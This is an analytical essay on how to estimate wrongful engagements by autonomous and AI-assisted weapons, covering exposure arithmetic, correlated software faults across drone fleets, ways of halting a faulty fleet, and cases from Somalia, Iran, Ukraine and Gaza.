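Wars rarely stay in one kind of terrain, so the campaign total should be calculated by dividing the campaign into phases and adding up N × f for each. *Parallel multiplicity and error discovery rate (EDR) in microarray experiments* defines the expected number of errors in the same way, as a sum of individual error rates, which may differ. Kish and colleagues apply the idea within a single flight by dividing it into short intervals, each with its own density of false targets, speed, search width and sensor threshold. The chance of no false attack is then e raised to minus the sum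 over all the intervals.

Here are the same 2,000 sorties and 400,000 non-targets in three phases, with software that does worse in the town:

| Phase | Sorties | Non-targets examined | f | Wrongful engagements | Correct engagements | Wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 800 | 16,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 | 1,200 | 0.1% |
| Farmland | 800 | 160,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 16 | 360 | 4% |
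| Town | 400 | 224,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 112 | 40 | 74% |
| Whole campaign | 2,000 | 400,000 | 1 in 3,100 | about 130 | 1,600 | 7.5% |

If f had stayed at 1 in 10,000 in the town, the total would still be 40, because the number of non-targets is the same as before. More than half of the wrongful engagements would have happened in the town.

It is reasonable to assume that f is worse in the town. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on his time leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, where he authorised an attack on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean but not in close combat on the ground. His main objection is that computers lack judgment and that better data won't fix this. But the burnt-out vehicles, rubble and unpredictably moving civilians he describes in a war-torn street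 also affect the calculation, because they give the weapon more non-targets to examine and make each one harder to classify.

The average of f across the phases should be weighted by the number of non-targets examined in each phase, because a sortie over the town involves 28 times as many chances for a mistake as one over the desert. Weighting by sorties instead gives an f of 1 in 5,600 and a predicted total of 72, which is far too low.

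A rate per engagement changes with the target share, so each phase would need its own value. An analyst who applied the desert rate of about one in 750 to every engagement in the campaign would predict two wrongful engagements instead of 130. Changing only the number of tanks does not change N × f, as long as the drones keep searching after an attack.

### Which inputs matter most

The total is the product of sorties, hours per sortie, non-targets per hour and f. Doubling any one of them doubles it, so in that sense they all matter equally. They are not equally uncertain, though. In the next table, one input at a time varies over a range that seems plausible from the examples so far, and the others stay at the values that give 40:

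| Input | Range | Expected wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per sortie | 1.5 to 2.5 | 30 to 50 |
| Sorties | 1,000 to 4,000 | 20 to 80 |
| Non-targets examined per hour | 1 (desert) to 950 (town) | 0.4 to 380 |
| False-attack rate f | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4 to 400 |
| Hit rate s | 0.5 to 0.99 | 40 |

The air force can set the hours and the sorties. The two inputs that could change the total a hundredfold, the number of look-alikes on the ground and the software's error rate on them, are hard to know before the campaign. Jacques wants any serious study of these munitions to vary one or the other and report how the results change. A single total with no range would leave out most of the planner's uncertainty.

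The hit rate has no direct effect on the total, only an indirect one through the recognition threshold, which moves s and f together.

An average f can also hide which types of object cause the most errors. In Jacques's example with three types of non-target, the type with the highest error rate makes up 30 percent of the objects but causes 60 percent of the false attacks. Halving the error rate on that type would reduce total false attacks by 30 percent, while halving it on the most common type, which makes up 60 percent of the objects, would reduce them by only 15 percent. Engineers with limited time should therefore multiply each type's error rate by the number of objects of that type before deciding which to work on.

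### Better software and a higher total

Now the manufacturer halves f, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The air force likes the new version and flies three times as many sorties. N rises to 1.2 million, and the expected total rises from 40 to 60.

Every rate in the unit table has halved in the meantime. One sortie in 100 now ends in a wrongful engagement instead of one in 50, and about 1.2 percent of engagements are wrongful instead of 2.4 percent. The manufacturer can truthfully call the weapon twice as safe while it hits 50 percent more civilians. The effect also occurs with much better weapons. If f starts at 1 in a million, the same two changes raise the chance of at least one wrongful engagement from 33 to 45 percent.

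The total falls only if f shrinks by a larger factor than N grows. That can be hard to achieve, because a low error rate is itself a reason to use a weapon more often. Writers for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, warn that AI can multiply both the number of targets one operator can engage and the number of accidents in war.

Better software still helps. If the air force had tripled its sorties with the old version, the expected total would have been 120. The extra sorties might also replace artillery fire that would have killed more people, but to find out, someone would have to compare totals rather than rates per sortie.

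*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares US air strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when the US military introduced Project Maven there. Maven uses computer vision to detect people and vehicles. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how it supports targeting by people, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. According to records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the share that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from about 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5.

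That is about nine harmful strikes before and at least 31 after. If the share had stayed at 1 in 7, the larger number of strikes would still have produced about 22 harmful ones. To keep the total at nine, the share would have had to fall to about 1 in 17.

These figures show how much of a rise in harm can come from volume alone. They can't show that Maven made the strikes more dangerous, because President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures also count bystanders killed in attacks on real targets, which f leaves out.

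### Working back from an allowance

The calculation also runs the other way. A government decides what total it could accept, and a planner works out the f that the weapon would need. The wording of the allowance makes a big difference:

| Allowance for the campaign | Expected total it permits | f needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four wrongful engagements on average | 4 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 90% chance of no more than four | 2.4 | 1 in 164,000 |
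| 90% chance of no more than one | 0.53 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 90% chance of none | 0.105 | 1 in 3.8 million |
| 99% chance of none | 0.01 | 1 in 40 million |

The first two rows are easy to confuse, but one limits the average to four failures per campaign and the other sets four as a ceiling. A weapon that averages four would exceed four in 37 percent of campaigns, so a government that means four as a ceiling needs a weapon with a lower failure rate.

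A campaign of 400,000 decisions has at least a 90 percent chance of no wrongful engagements if each decision has at most a 1 in 4 million chance of causing one. This limit comes from a shortcut called the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of failure, here 10 percent, by the number of decisions. It is slightly stricter than the exact limit for independent errors, but it holds even if the errors aren't independent.

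An average of four can be divided in the same way. It comes to one wrongful engagement per 500 sorties, per 1,000 hours or per 100,000 non-targets. Spread evenly over a uniform campaign, these are the same limit. Over the desert, the farmland and the town they are not:

| Phase | Same f everywhere: expected total | Same risk per sortie: expected total | Same risk per sortie: f needed |
|---|---|---|---|
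| Desert | 0.16 | 1.6 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Farmland | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Town | 2.24 | 0.8 | 1 in 280,000 |

Both columns of expected totals add up to four. Giving every sortie the same risk cuts the danger to people in the town by almost two thirds, but it allows ten times as many wrongful engagements in the desert. It also works only if the software can reach a rate of 1 in 280,000 among ruins. If it can't, the air force would have to fly fewer or shorter sorties over the town.

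Kish and colleagues leave the cap on false attacks per flight to "the designer or mission planner" and use 0.2 in their main example. Over 2,000 flights, that cap would permit 400 false-target attacks. To allow only four, the cap would have to be 0.002 per flight, and by their formulas the munition would then attack its target on fewer than 1 percent of flights, or about 16 times in the whole campaign. To keep the chance of attacking the target at its earlier 48 percent, their measure of sensor quality, c, would have to rise from 100 to about 9,000. Someone who sets the cap by considering only one flight at a time might never notice that the sensor is far from good enough for the campaign.

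The planner also has to redo the division when the campaign changes. If the fighting in the town lasts twice as long as expected and takes 800 sorties, the drones will examine another 224,000 non-targets there. To stay within the town's original share of 2.24, f would have to fall to 1 in 200,000, or each sortie would have to be half as long. When data from the field show that a risk is higher than people thought, the Department of Defense's system-safety standard requires the responsible authority to formally accept the revised risk.

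An allowance is only for planning. If an air force has hit no civilians by the last week of a campaign, that does not give it the right to hit four civilian vehicles.

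## When many weapons share the same error

The drones in a real fleet run copies of the same program, so they share its errors. If the program mistakes a certain kind of tractor for a tank, every drone that meets such a tractor may attack it. The formula for the chance of at least one wrongful engagement does not account for this, because it assumes that each target decision is independent of the others. Under that assumption, one drone's mistake gives a commander no reason to distrust the next drone.

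Scharre (2016) gives an example from aviation in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security. Eight US F-22 fighters were on their first deployment to the Pacific when they crossed the international date line and their onboard computers shut down. All eight aircraft ran the same code and crossed the same line, so the shutdowns were in effect a single failure. Multiplying eight small probabilities, as if the shutdowns were independent, would have made the event seem practically impossible.

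Weapons that run copies of the same image classifier can share errors that come from its training images as well as its code, because none of the copies was trained on whatever those images left out. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, regard the risks of such classifiers as systematic, and warn that even rigorously tested weapons may behave harmfully in the field.

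A shared map can also spread an error. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map drawn by a person. If an air force loaded one wrong map into 50 such drones, the same error could affect all 50 flights.

The enemy can also cause shared errors. Scharre lists hacking, feeding a weapon false data, and exploiting its predictable behaviour. A trick that works on one weapon will probably work on its copies, and the enemy can save it until many of them are in the air.

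### Why copies differ from people

Scharre compares four weapons that hunt radars and could all use the same sensor and software. The two drones were hypothetical when he wrote. If the software began to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars, the damage would depend on how far each weapon could search and how soon a person could step in:

| Weapon | Search | Wrong targets before a person can step in |
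|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | About four and a half minutes, narrow view | One |
| Harpy loitering munition | More than two and a half hours, wide area | One each, including any that the crew can't recall |
| Drone that needs approval for each attack | Hours, wide area | One missile at a time |
| Drone that attacks without approval | Hours, wide area | As many as it has missiles for |

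He then asks militaries to consider the total damage that all the weapons of one type operating at the same time could do, which he calls their aggregate damage potential. Fifty autonomous drones with four missiles each could attack 200 wrong targets before running out of missiles.

People also make mistakes, but Scharre calls human mistakes "idiosyncratic". One person's error can kill many, yet he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers across a battlefield would all make the same one. This variety protects an army against mass failure even if each soldier makes mistakes more often than the software does.

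Soldiers can also share an error, because they share orders, intelligence and doctrine. In Scharre's own main case, Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same software. A more recent case is the US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, where people chose the target. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the group identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children.

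The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed a fence between the two by 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In a letter to the US defense secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) writes that an analyst had reportedly questioned the target as early as 2019, but officials kept revalidating it. Every missile hit the compound because of the same outdated information. Just Security counts three missiles, and Erfan (2026) counts two in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

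Software did not remove the shared error. Some staff at US Central Command had expected the Maven targeting platform to flag outdated information, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports. Palantir, which makes the platform, said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

The reply weakens Scharre's contrast but doesn't overturn it. An analyst did notice that the building had changed, which supports his view that people vary. But the analyst's finding went into a system that wasn't connected to the main database, and The New Arab, citing CNN, reports that senior officials bypassed separate warnings about old intelligence to move faster. Variety among people protects civilians only if one person's doubt can stop an attack. An autonomous weapon using the same target list would have been subject to the list's errors as well as its own.

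### Two munitions over the same wreck

Jacques studied shared error on a smaller scale, where several search munitions may fly over the same object. He points out that planners can't treat each flight as if it searched a new battlefield, since the tank and the wrecks stay where they are.

In his example with three types of non-target, a false report by one munition raises the chance that a second munition repeats it from 10 to 14.5 percent. If the first makes no false report, the second's chance of making one falls to 9.5 percent. The connection would be much stronger if the software always mistook a tenth of non-targets for targets and never mistook the rest. The average false-report rate would still be 10 percent, but the second munition would repeat every mistake the first made.

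Munitions on the same path also view each object from the same angle, and recognition software works better from some angles than others, so they can make the same errors. Where false targets greatly outnumber real ones, this is bad for the army because both munitions may dive at the same wreck. Jacques therefore advises planners to shift the paths sideways and have the munitions approach from different angles. He adds that this makes the errors less correlated but not independent.

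Different paths also help because the munitions then encounter objects in a different order. In one of his simulations with frequent false attacks, two munitions destroyed the only target in 20 percent of runs when they flew the same path in the same direction, and in 26 percent when they flew it from opposite ends.

Whether varying the angles protects civilians depends on how the munitions decide to attack. If each one decides alone, varying the angles doesn't necessarily lower the average number of false attacks, because two munitions that would both have dived at one bus may instead hit two different vehicles. If both have to agree before they attack, varying the angles does protect civilians. In Jacques's example, both would misjudge the same object 1.45 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent and 10 percent if they always matched.

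### The same average, a different spread

In the campaign of 400,000 decisions, an f of 1 in 10,000 gave an expected total of 40 wrongful engagements. Suppose instead that the software has a 2 percent chance of containing a fault that raises f to 1 in 200 in every drone, and makes no errors without the fault. A campaign with the fault would have about 2,000 wrongful engagements. The expected total is 2 percent of 2,000, which is again 40.

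The two fleets therefore have the same expected rate in every unit. Expected numbers add up the same way whether or not the errors are connected, so N × f still gives the right average, 40 errors per campaign. But with independent errors, 19 campaigns out of 20 would have between about 28 and 53 errors. With the shared fault, 98 campaigns out of 100 would have none and two would have about 2,000.

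Most real fleets probably fall somewhere between these extremes. A beta-binomial model can describe them. The model first draws one value of f at random for the whole campaign, then applies that error rate to each decision independently. The value might be low because the country resembles the training images, or high because the enemy has found a good disguise. The more f can vary from one campaign to another, the more widely the totals spread, an effect called overdispersion.

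The table compares four fleets that all average 40 wrongful engagements. The second column applies Jacques's calculation to a whole fleet and gives the chance that a decision is wrong when another decision in the same campaign was wrong:

| How errors are connected | Chance of an error, given another error | Campaigns with none | Total exceeded in 1 campaign in 20 | Total exceeded in 1 campaign in 100 |
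|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10,000 | Practically 0% | About 51 | About 55 |
| Beta-binomial, f varies moderately | 2 in 10,000 | 2% | About 120 | About 185 |
| Beta-binomial, f varies strongly | 11 in 10,000 | 55% | About 230 | About 635 |
| Fault in all drones or in none | 50 in 10,000 | 98% | 0 | About 2,000 |

In the second row, one error raises the chance of each further error only from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Nobody could detect such a weak connection by comparing two drones. But over 400,000 decisions, it raises the standard deviation of the total number of errors (roughly, its typical distance from the average) from about 6 to about 40.

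### Buying from two suppliers

An air force could try to reduce the risk of a fleet-wide fault by buying half its drones from another company. Suppose each company's software has an independent 2 percent chance of the fault. The average stays at 40 wrongful engagements per campaign. The chance that at least one half of the fleet has the fault rises to about 4 percent, but nearly all of those campaigns would have 1,000 wrongful engagements instead of 2,000. Both halves would have the fault in only one campaign in 2,500.

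That last figure is correct only if the two programs fail independently, and experiments with other software suggest they may not. *N-version programming* means having several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that their mistakes differ. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tried it with AI coding agents. Using the specification for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor, they collected 48 versions from five agents running 23 different models.

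*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that failures coincided on 429 of a million test inputs, almost four times the roughly 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Separate development still has some value, since 27 of the versions never failed and a fleet could have used one of those. But nobody can be sure before a war which versions they are.

Using a different model to check the software may not solve the problem either. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied groups of language models that write and review code together. The groups reduced security flaws by up to half overall, but across different models, some types of flaw became more common from round to round because the writers kept introducing them and the reviewers missed them. Neither experiment tested target recognition, but both suggest that two suppliers who train on the same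 pictures of tanks should expect some of the same mistakes.

### What a week's delay costs

At 10,000 decisions a day, the campaign lasts 40 days and the faulty drones make 50 wrongful engagements a day. The total then depends on how long the air force takes to stop them:

| Time until the drones stop | Wrongful engagements if the fault is present | Average over all campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50 | 1 |
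| 1 week | 350 | 7 |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 30 |
| Never (40 days) | 2,000 | 40 |

Stopping within a week cuts the average from 40 wrongful engagements to 7. An air force whose drones err independently can't get the same reduction, because its drones make about one wrongful engagement a day and there may be no common fault to find. A shared fault can do more damage than scattered errors, but investigators then have only one thing to fix.

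The first sign of the fault could come from the air force's own records. The drones in this campaign make 1,600 correct attacks, or 40 a day, and the fault would raise the daily total to 90. An officer could notice that change without knowing what the drones were hitting. Scharre describes how stock exchanges use "circuit breakers" to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and notes that militaries would have to build their own for war. A rule that grounded the fleet after, say, 60 attacks in a day would catch this fault on the first or second day. But it would also ground the fleet when an enemy armoured division arrived, and an enemy who knew the rule could trigger it with decoys.

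Smaller faults take longer to notice. If wrongful engagements usually average one a day and a software update doubles that rate, an analyst would expect 14 in a week instead of seven. At the usual rate, chance alone produces 14 or more in about one week out of 80, so fairly strong evidence requires roughly a week of complete reports.

Complete reports are hard to get because somebody has to find out what each drone hit. The side that launched the drone may not learn this from the drone itself. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) describes a Russian drone that had no link to an operator when it killed three people in Ukraine.

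People who know about an error may not admit it or correct others like it. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike, 凤凰网 reports, and a source told CNN that officials knew within days how it had happened. Five months later, the Pentagon had still not published its findings. The school's entry was probably not the only outdated one, since CNN's report, carried by KEYT, describes broader gaps in the Pentagon's targeting database.

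Even a known fault can stay in service. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) discusses a fatal Patriot failure caused by an error in the system's clock, which grew while the battery was running. After eight hours, the error had reached 20 percent of the range gate, the window in which the radar looked for an incoming missile. Any other battery running the same software for as long would have had the same error. This was not a wrongful engagement, because the battery missed a real target. Engineers had identified a software fix shortly before the incident.

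A halt also works only on weapons that have not yet flown or that can still receive an order. Stopping at noon saves about half of that day's victims if the air force launches its 50 daily sorties one after another, but none if it launches all 50 drones at dawn and cannot recall them. Scharre credits the Patriot's operators with preventing the 2003 shootdowns from turning into mass friendly fire, because they could stop the system once it went wrong. But they had more than a week between the two shootdowns, whereas a faulty fleet might do most of its damage in one morning.

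### The mean, the chance of any, or the worst plausible total

The mean is useful for comparing weapons over the long run, for example when a government asks whether drones or artillery would hit fewer civilians. But with a shared fault, the mean depends on the 2 percent estimate, which is close to a guess. Scharre recalls that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If experts disagreed as widely about this fault, the expected total without a halt would range from 20 to 0.02.

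The chance of any wrongful engagement matters most when the first incident would do the most damage, as on a patrol during a fragile ceasefire. There the fleet with the shared fault is the better choice, because it has a 2 percent chance of an incident, while the fleet with independent errors is almost certain to have one. But the chance of any wrongful engagement would be a poor test for approving a large campaign. With independent errors, a 90 percent chance of no wrongful engagements required an f of 1 in 3.8 million. The fleet with the shared fault meets the same requirement with an average f of 1 in 10,000, and could still hit 2,000 civilian vehicles.

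The worst plausible total is the best guide for deciding how many drones to fly at once, how many missiles they should carry and whether they need a link that can stop them. A planner shouldn't define it only by a percentile, because the result can depend heavily on which percentile is chosen. For the fleet with the shared fault, the 95th percentile of the campaign total is zero, while the 99th is about 2,000.

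It is safer to assume the fault is present and multiply the decisions per day by the faulty f and by the number of days until a halt. With a week's delay, that gives 350. The faulty f is still uncertain, but the air force can control the number of flights and rehearse the halt to time it. If 350 is more than the government could accept, the air force should start with fewer drones or find a faster way to stop them, even though the average is only seven.

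## How many target decisions recent wars contain

Ukraine's drone units flew 449,000 combat missions in July 2026 alone, according to *Українські дронарі уразили 226 тисяч цілей окупантів за місяць* (Чиренко, 2026), so a campaign of 400,000 target decisions is not large by comparison. People chose the targets on nearly all of those missions, but the total gives an idea of how many decisions software would make if it took over from the pilots.

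### Two million drone hits in Ukraine

Ukrainian crews film their strikes and upload the video to DELTA, the army's battlefield software. Specialists at Brave1, a government programme for defence technology, then check the footage. The published counts for 2026 come in several units:

| Period in 2026 | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January | About 105,800 | Drone hits |
| June | Over 200,000 | Drone hits |
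| July | 226,000 | Targets hit by drone units |
| July | 449,000 | Combat missions by drone units |
| September | 1.8 million | Results of completed missions |
| October | 257,264 | Drone hits |
| About six months from March | Over 3 million | Strike missions by drones and artillery |
| January to mid-November | Over 2 million | Drone hits |

The January, October and yearly figures are from Ukraine's defence ministry, as reported in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). The June figure, which averages more than 6,600 hits a day, is from Компьютерное Обозрение's *Щодня у систему DELTA додається понад 6600 уражень за допомогою дронів* (2026). By October the daily average was about 8,300. A government at war has reasons to publish high numbers, but the video checks make these figures more credible than unsupported claims.

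A hit means that the drone struck the target its crew had chosen, whether or not the strike destroyed it. The targets include tanks, trucks, motorcycles, boats, command posts, oil refineries and other drones. A hit is close to an engagement as defined here, except that attacks that missed don't count. Drones account for over 95 percent of battlefield strikes, according to the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (cited in Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), so the totals cover most of what Ukraine's army attacks.

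Monthly hits rose almost two and a half times between January and October, but Russian casualties barely changed. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) gives 29,572 soldiers killed or wounded by drones in January and 27,829 in the first 25 days of October. That is about 28 casualties per 100 hits in January and 13 in October. Most of the growth must have come from hits on other kinds of target, or from better record-keeping. The army began large-scale use of Mission Control, the part of DELTA where crews log their results, only in March, so part of the rise may reflect more complete logging rather than extra exposure.

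"Mission" also has more than one meaning in these counts. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Mission Control за пів року зафіксував понад 3 млн місій ураження* (2026) reports over three million strike missions in about half a year, or roughly 500,000 a month. That fits the 449,000 for July, since the larger figure includes artillery. But the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) reports 1.8 million mission results for September, which most likely include reconnaissance, supply and other flights that attacked nothing. If 45 attacks in a month hit the wrong thing, the rate would be about 1 in 10,000 strike missions or 1 in 40,000 missions of all kinds.

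The July figures give about two missions for every hit. They don't give the number of drones per hit, because a crew might send a second drone after the first fails, or drop several bombs from one drone.

Ukraine's records also give a lower limit for the number of Russian drone sorties. Ukrainian units hit 408,000 Russian drones in just under ten months, or almost 1,400 a day. About 248,000 were fixed-wing drones, 125,000 were multirotor drones and 35,000 were Shahed-type long-range attack drones. Each drone hit represents one sortie, except for any that survived and flew again, and the drones that got through add to the total.

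### Who chose the targets

Most of these drones were not autonomous weapons. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator has picked the target. The software then locks on to the target and steers the drone into it, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link.

With this kind of guidance, the person makes the target decision, and the software only has to track the same object until impact. It can still kill the wrong people, for example if the lock jumps from a truck to a bus it is passing. The exposure for that failure is the number of locks, at most a few per flight, and the failure rate would not measure how well the software can tell a truck from a bus by itself.

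The published totals don't separate drones with automatic final guidance from drones that pilots fly by hand all the way, so they can't show what share of two million hits involved software in either role.

### From hits to decisions

Each hit represents one decision to attack. A count of hits leaves out attacks that missed, which in July might have been about as numerous as the hits. It also leaves out the objects a pilot looked at and passed over, which would be most of an autonomous weapon's exposure.

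How many there are per mission depends on the kind of flight. If a reconnaissance drone has already found a vehicle and the attack drone flies straight to it, the pilot may look at one or two other things on the way. A drone that patrols a supply road for half an hour may pass a hundred. The next table takes July's 449,000 missions and supposes that software made all the target decisions. Both the number of non-targets per mission and the false-attack rates are hypothetical:

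| Non-targets examined per mission | Decisions on non-targets in the month | False-target attacks if f is 1 in 10,000 | False-target attacks if f is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 449,000 | 45 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 million | about 450 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 45 million | about 4,500 | 45 |

In the middle row, with f at 1 in 10,000, the army would make about 450 false-target attacks a month, or 5,400 a year. If it still hit 226,000 valid targets, 0.2 percent of its hits would be on false targets, and a minister could accurately report that 99.8 percent were on valid ones.

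If the earlier example's ratio of four in 19 applied, about 95 of the 450 would be wrongful engagements, hitting civilians, protected objects or friendly forces. The share might be lower near the front, where most residents have fled and destroyed vehicles line the roads, and would be higher over a city.

Attacks on drones, which made up roughly a fifth of Ukraine's hits in 2026, need to be calculated separately. An interceptor that hunts drones encounters few civilians it could mistake for a target, and its most likely error is to destroy a drone from its own side. That counts as a wrongful engagement under the definition used here, but the loss is usually equipment rather than lives. Applying a single f to all 449,000 missions would combine these errors with ones that are much more likely to kill people.

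Software already examines battlefield objects on a large scale in Ukraine, though people decide what to do about them. Averre reports that a detection system called Avengers analyses more than 100,000 video streams each month. Suppose each stream shows 50 non-targets and the software wrongly marks one in 1,000 of them as a target. Operators would have to reject 5,000 false detections a month, and if they caught 99 percent, they would miss 50. Without operators, all 5,000 would get through, and the software's error rate would have to fall a hundredfold to bring the number back to 50.

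DELTA's count of hits can't supply the missing f. Units earn points for verified hits and spend them on new equipment, so crews have an incentive to upload footage of a burning tank but not of a burning family car.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small drone that looks like a model airplane, crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August the New York Times reported the Ukrainian investigation's findings in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

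According to the investigators, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it was near, onboard software chose the exact point to hit, most likely the propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

The investigators had several reasons for concluding that no pilot was in control. The Molniyas that struck the city carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. The drones also contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, so the investigators could read its contents. They found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course, and code showing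 which types of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

The lack of an antenna and signals is weak evidence that software chose the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna and sends no signals either. Kramer mentions that armies in this war already used such drones. The terrain pictures explain how the Molniya found its way, but they don't show that it chose a target. The conclusion that software picked the target depends mainly on the code, and outsiders have only the word of Ukrainian officials and the experts they consulted about that code.

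Reporters photographed Jetson modules in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. But Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building beside the station. The investigators are probably right about how the weapon worked, but nobody has shown whether its software had recognised a tank, or what it had selected, when it hit the wall.

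The strike is hard to classify in a table of errors. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has been aiming its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. If so, the software may have looked for what its makers trained it to find. People chose a civilian target, and the drone then flew badly. The strike would add no errors to a manufacturer's figure for f, but it would add three deaths to a count of civilians killed per sortie.

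No meaningful rate per sortie exists for these drones yet. One fatal flight in a group of six would be 17 percent, but Ukraine says Russia has been testing the drones in Zaporizhzhia since May and has sent them in waves. Neither Kramer nor Meduza gives the total number of flights. If there were 200, one fatal flight would be 0.5 percent.

Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested systems in Crimea that select targets independently, and Meduza knew of no deaths from these trials. An earlier test killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten autonomous quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier. They had been instructed to destroy everything they encountered.

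Under an order like that, f is 100 percent by design. The weapon attacks whatever it detects, so the expected number of false-target attacks is the number of non-targets it detects, up to the number of warheads. Civilians are protected only if none are there. That might be true for ten drones on one day over an emptied stretch of front, but it would be reckless to assume it for ten thousand drones over a year.

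### What Lavender's 10 percent means

In Gaza, people also approved the attacks, but a program helped choose whom to attack. The best-known account is Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news outlet +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system that scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents on how likely each was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

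The 10 percent figure comes from early in the war, when intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that about 90 percent were affiliated with the groups, and the army then approved wide use of the list.

So the 10 percent is a share of the people marked, comparable to the wrongful share of engagements, and the earlier figure of about 3,700 wrong names holds. That figure is uncertain because the 10 percent comes from a sample. If the sample contained, say, 300 people, the true share could easily have been anywhere from 7 to 14 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people. The result also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. One officer told Abraham that the number of people on the list changed all the time, depending on how broadly the army defined a militant.

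The false-attack rate is much lower. If Lavender scored all 2.3 million residents, 3,700 errors amount to about 1 in 610 non-militants. The rate rises to about 1 in 125 if only half a million people were serious candidates.

Here is N × f for a population of that size. It takes N to be about 2.27 million non-militants and assumes that the program always finds the same 33,300 militants. Apart from 1 in 610, the rates are hypothetical:

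| Chance of wrongly marking a non-militant | People wrongly marked | Wrong share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 22,700 | 41% |
| 1 in 610 | about 3,700 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 227 | 0.7% |

Even a program that was right about 99 percent of non-militants would have produced a list on which two people in five didn't belong.

A person could be on the list without being attacked, and the Israeli military's reply relied on this distinction. In a statement to the Guardian, the military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said such systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that the database was not a list of people the army could attack.

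Abraham's sources described a much less thorough check. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to make sure the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The dispute greatly affects the estimated number of wrongly approved targets. If analysts examined each person independently and caught nine errors in ten, about 370 of the 3,700 wrong names would have remained. If they checked only the person's sex, nearly all the men among the 3,700 would have stayed on the list, and the error rate among approved targets would be close to 10 percent. The military's statement does not include the number of names analysts rejected, which would do more to settle the dispute than anything either side has published.

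Neither version includes the people near the target. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The military rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

### Old entries on a target list in Iran

The US strike on the girls' school in Minab, Iran, also started from a list, and investigators have traced it to outdated information. But one known error is not enough to calculate an error rate. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many database entries officers used in the campaign and how many of those were out of date.

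The number of missiles would be a poor denominator, because all the missiles that hit the compound came from one mistaken entry.

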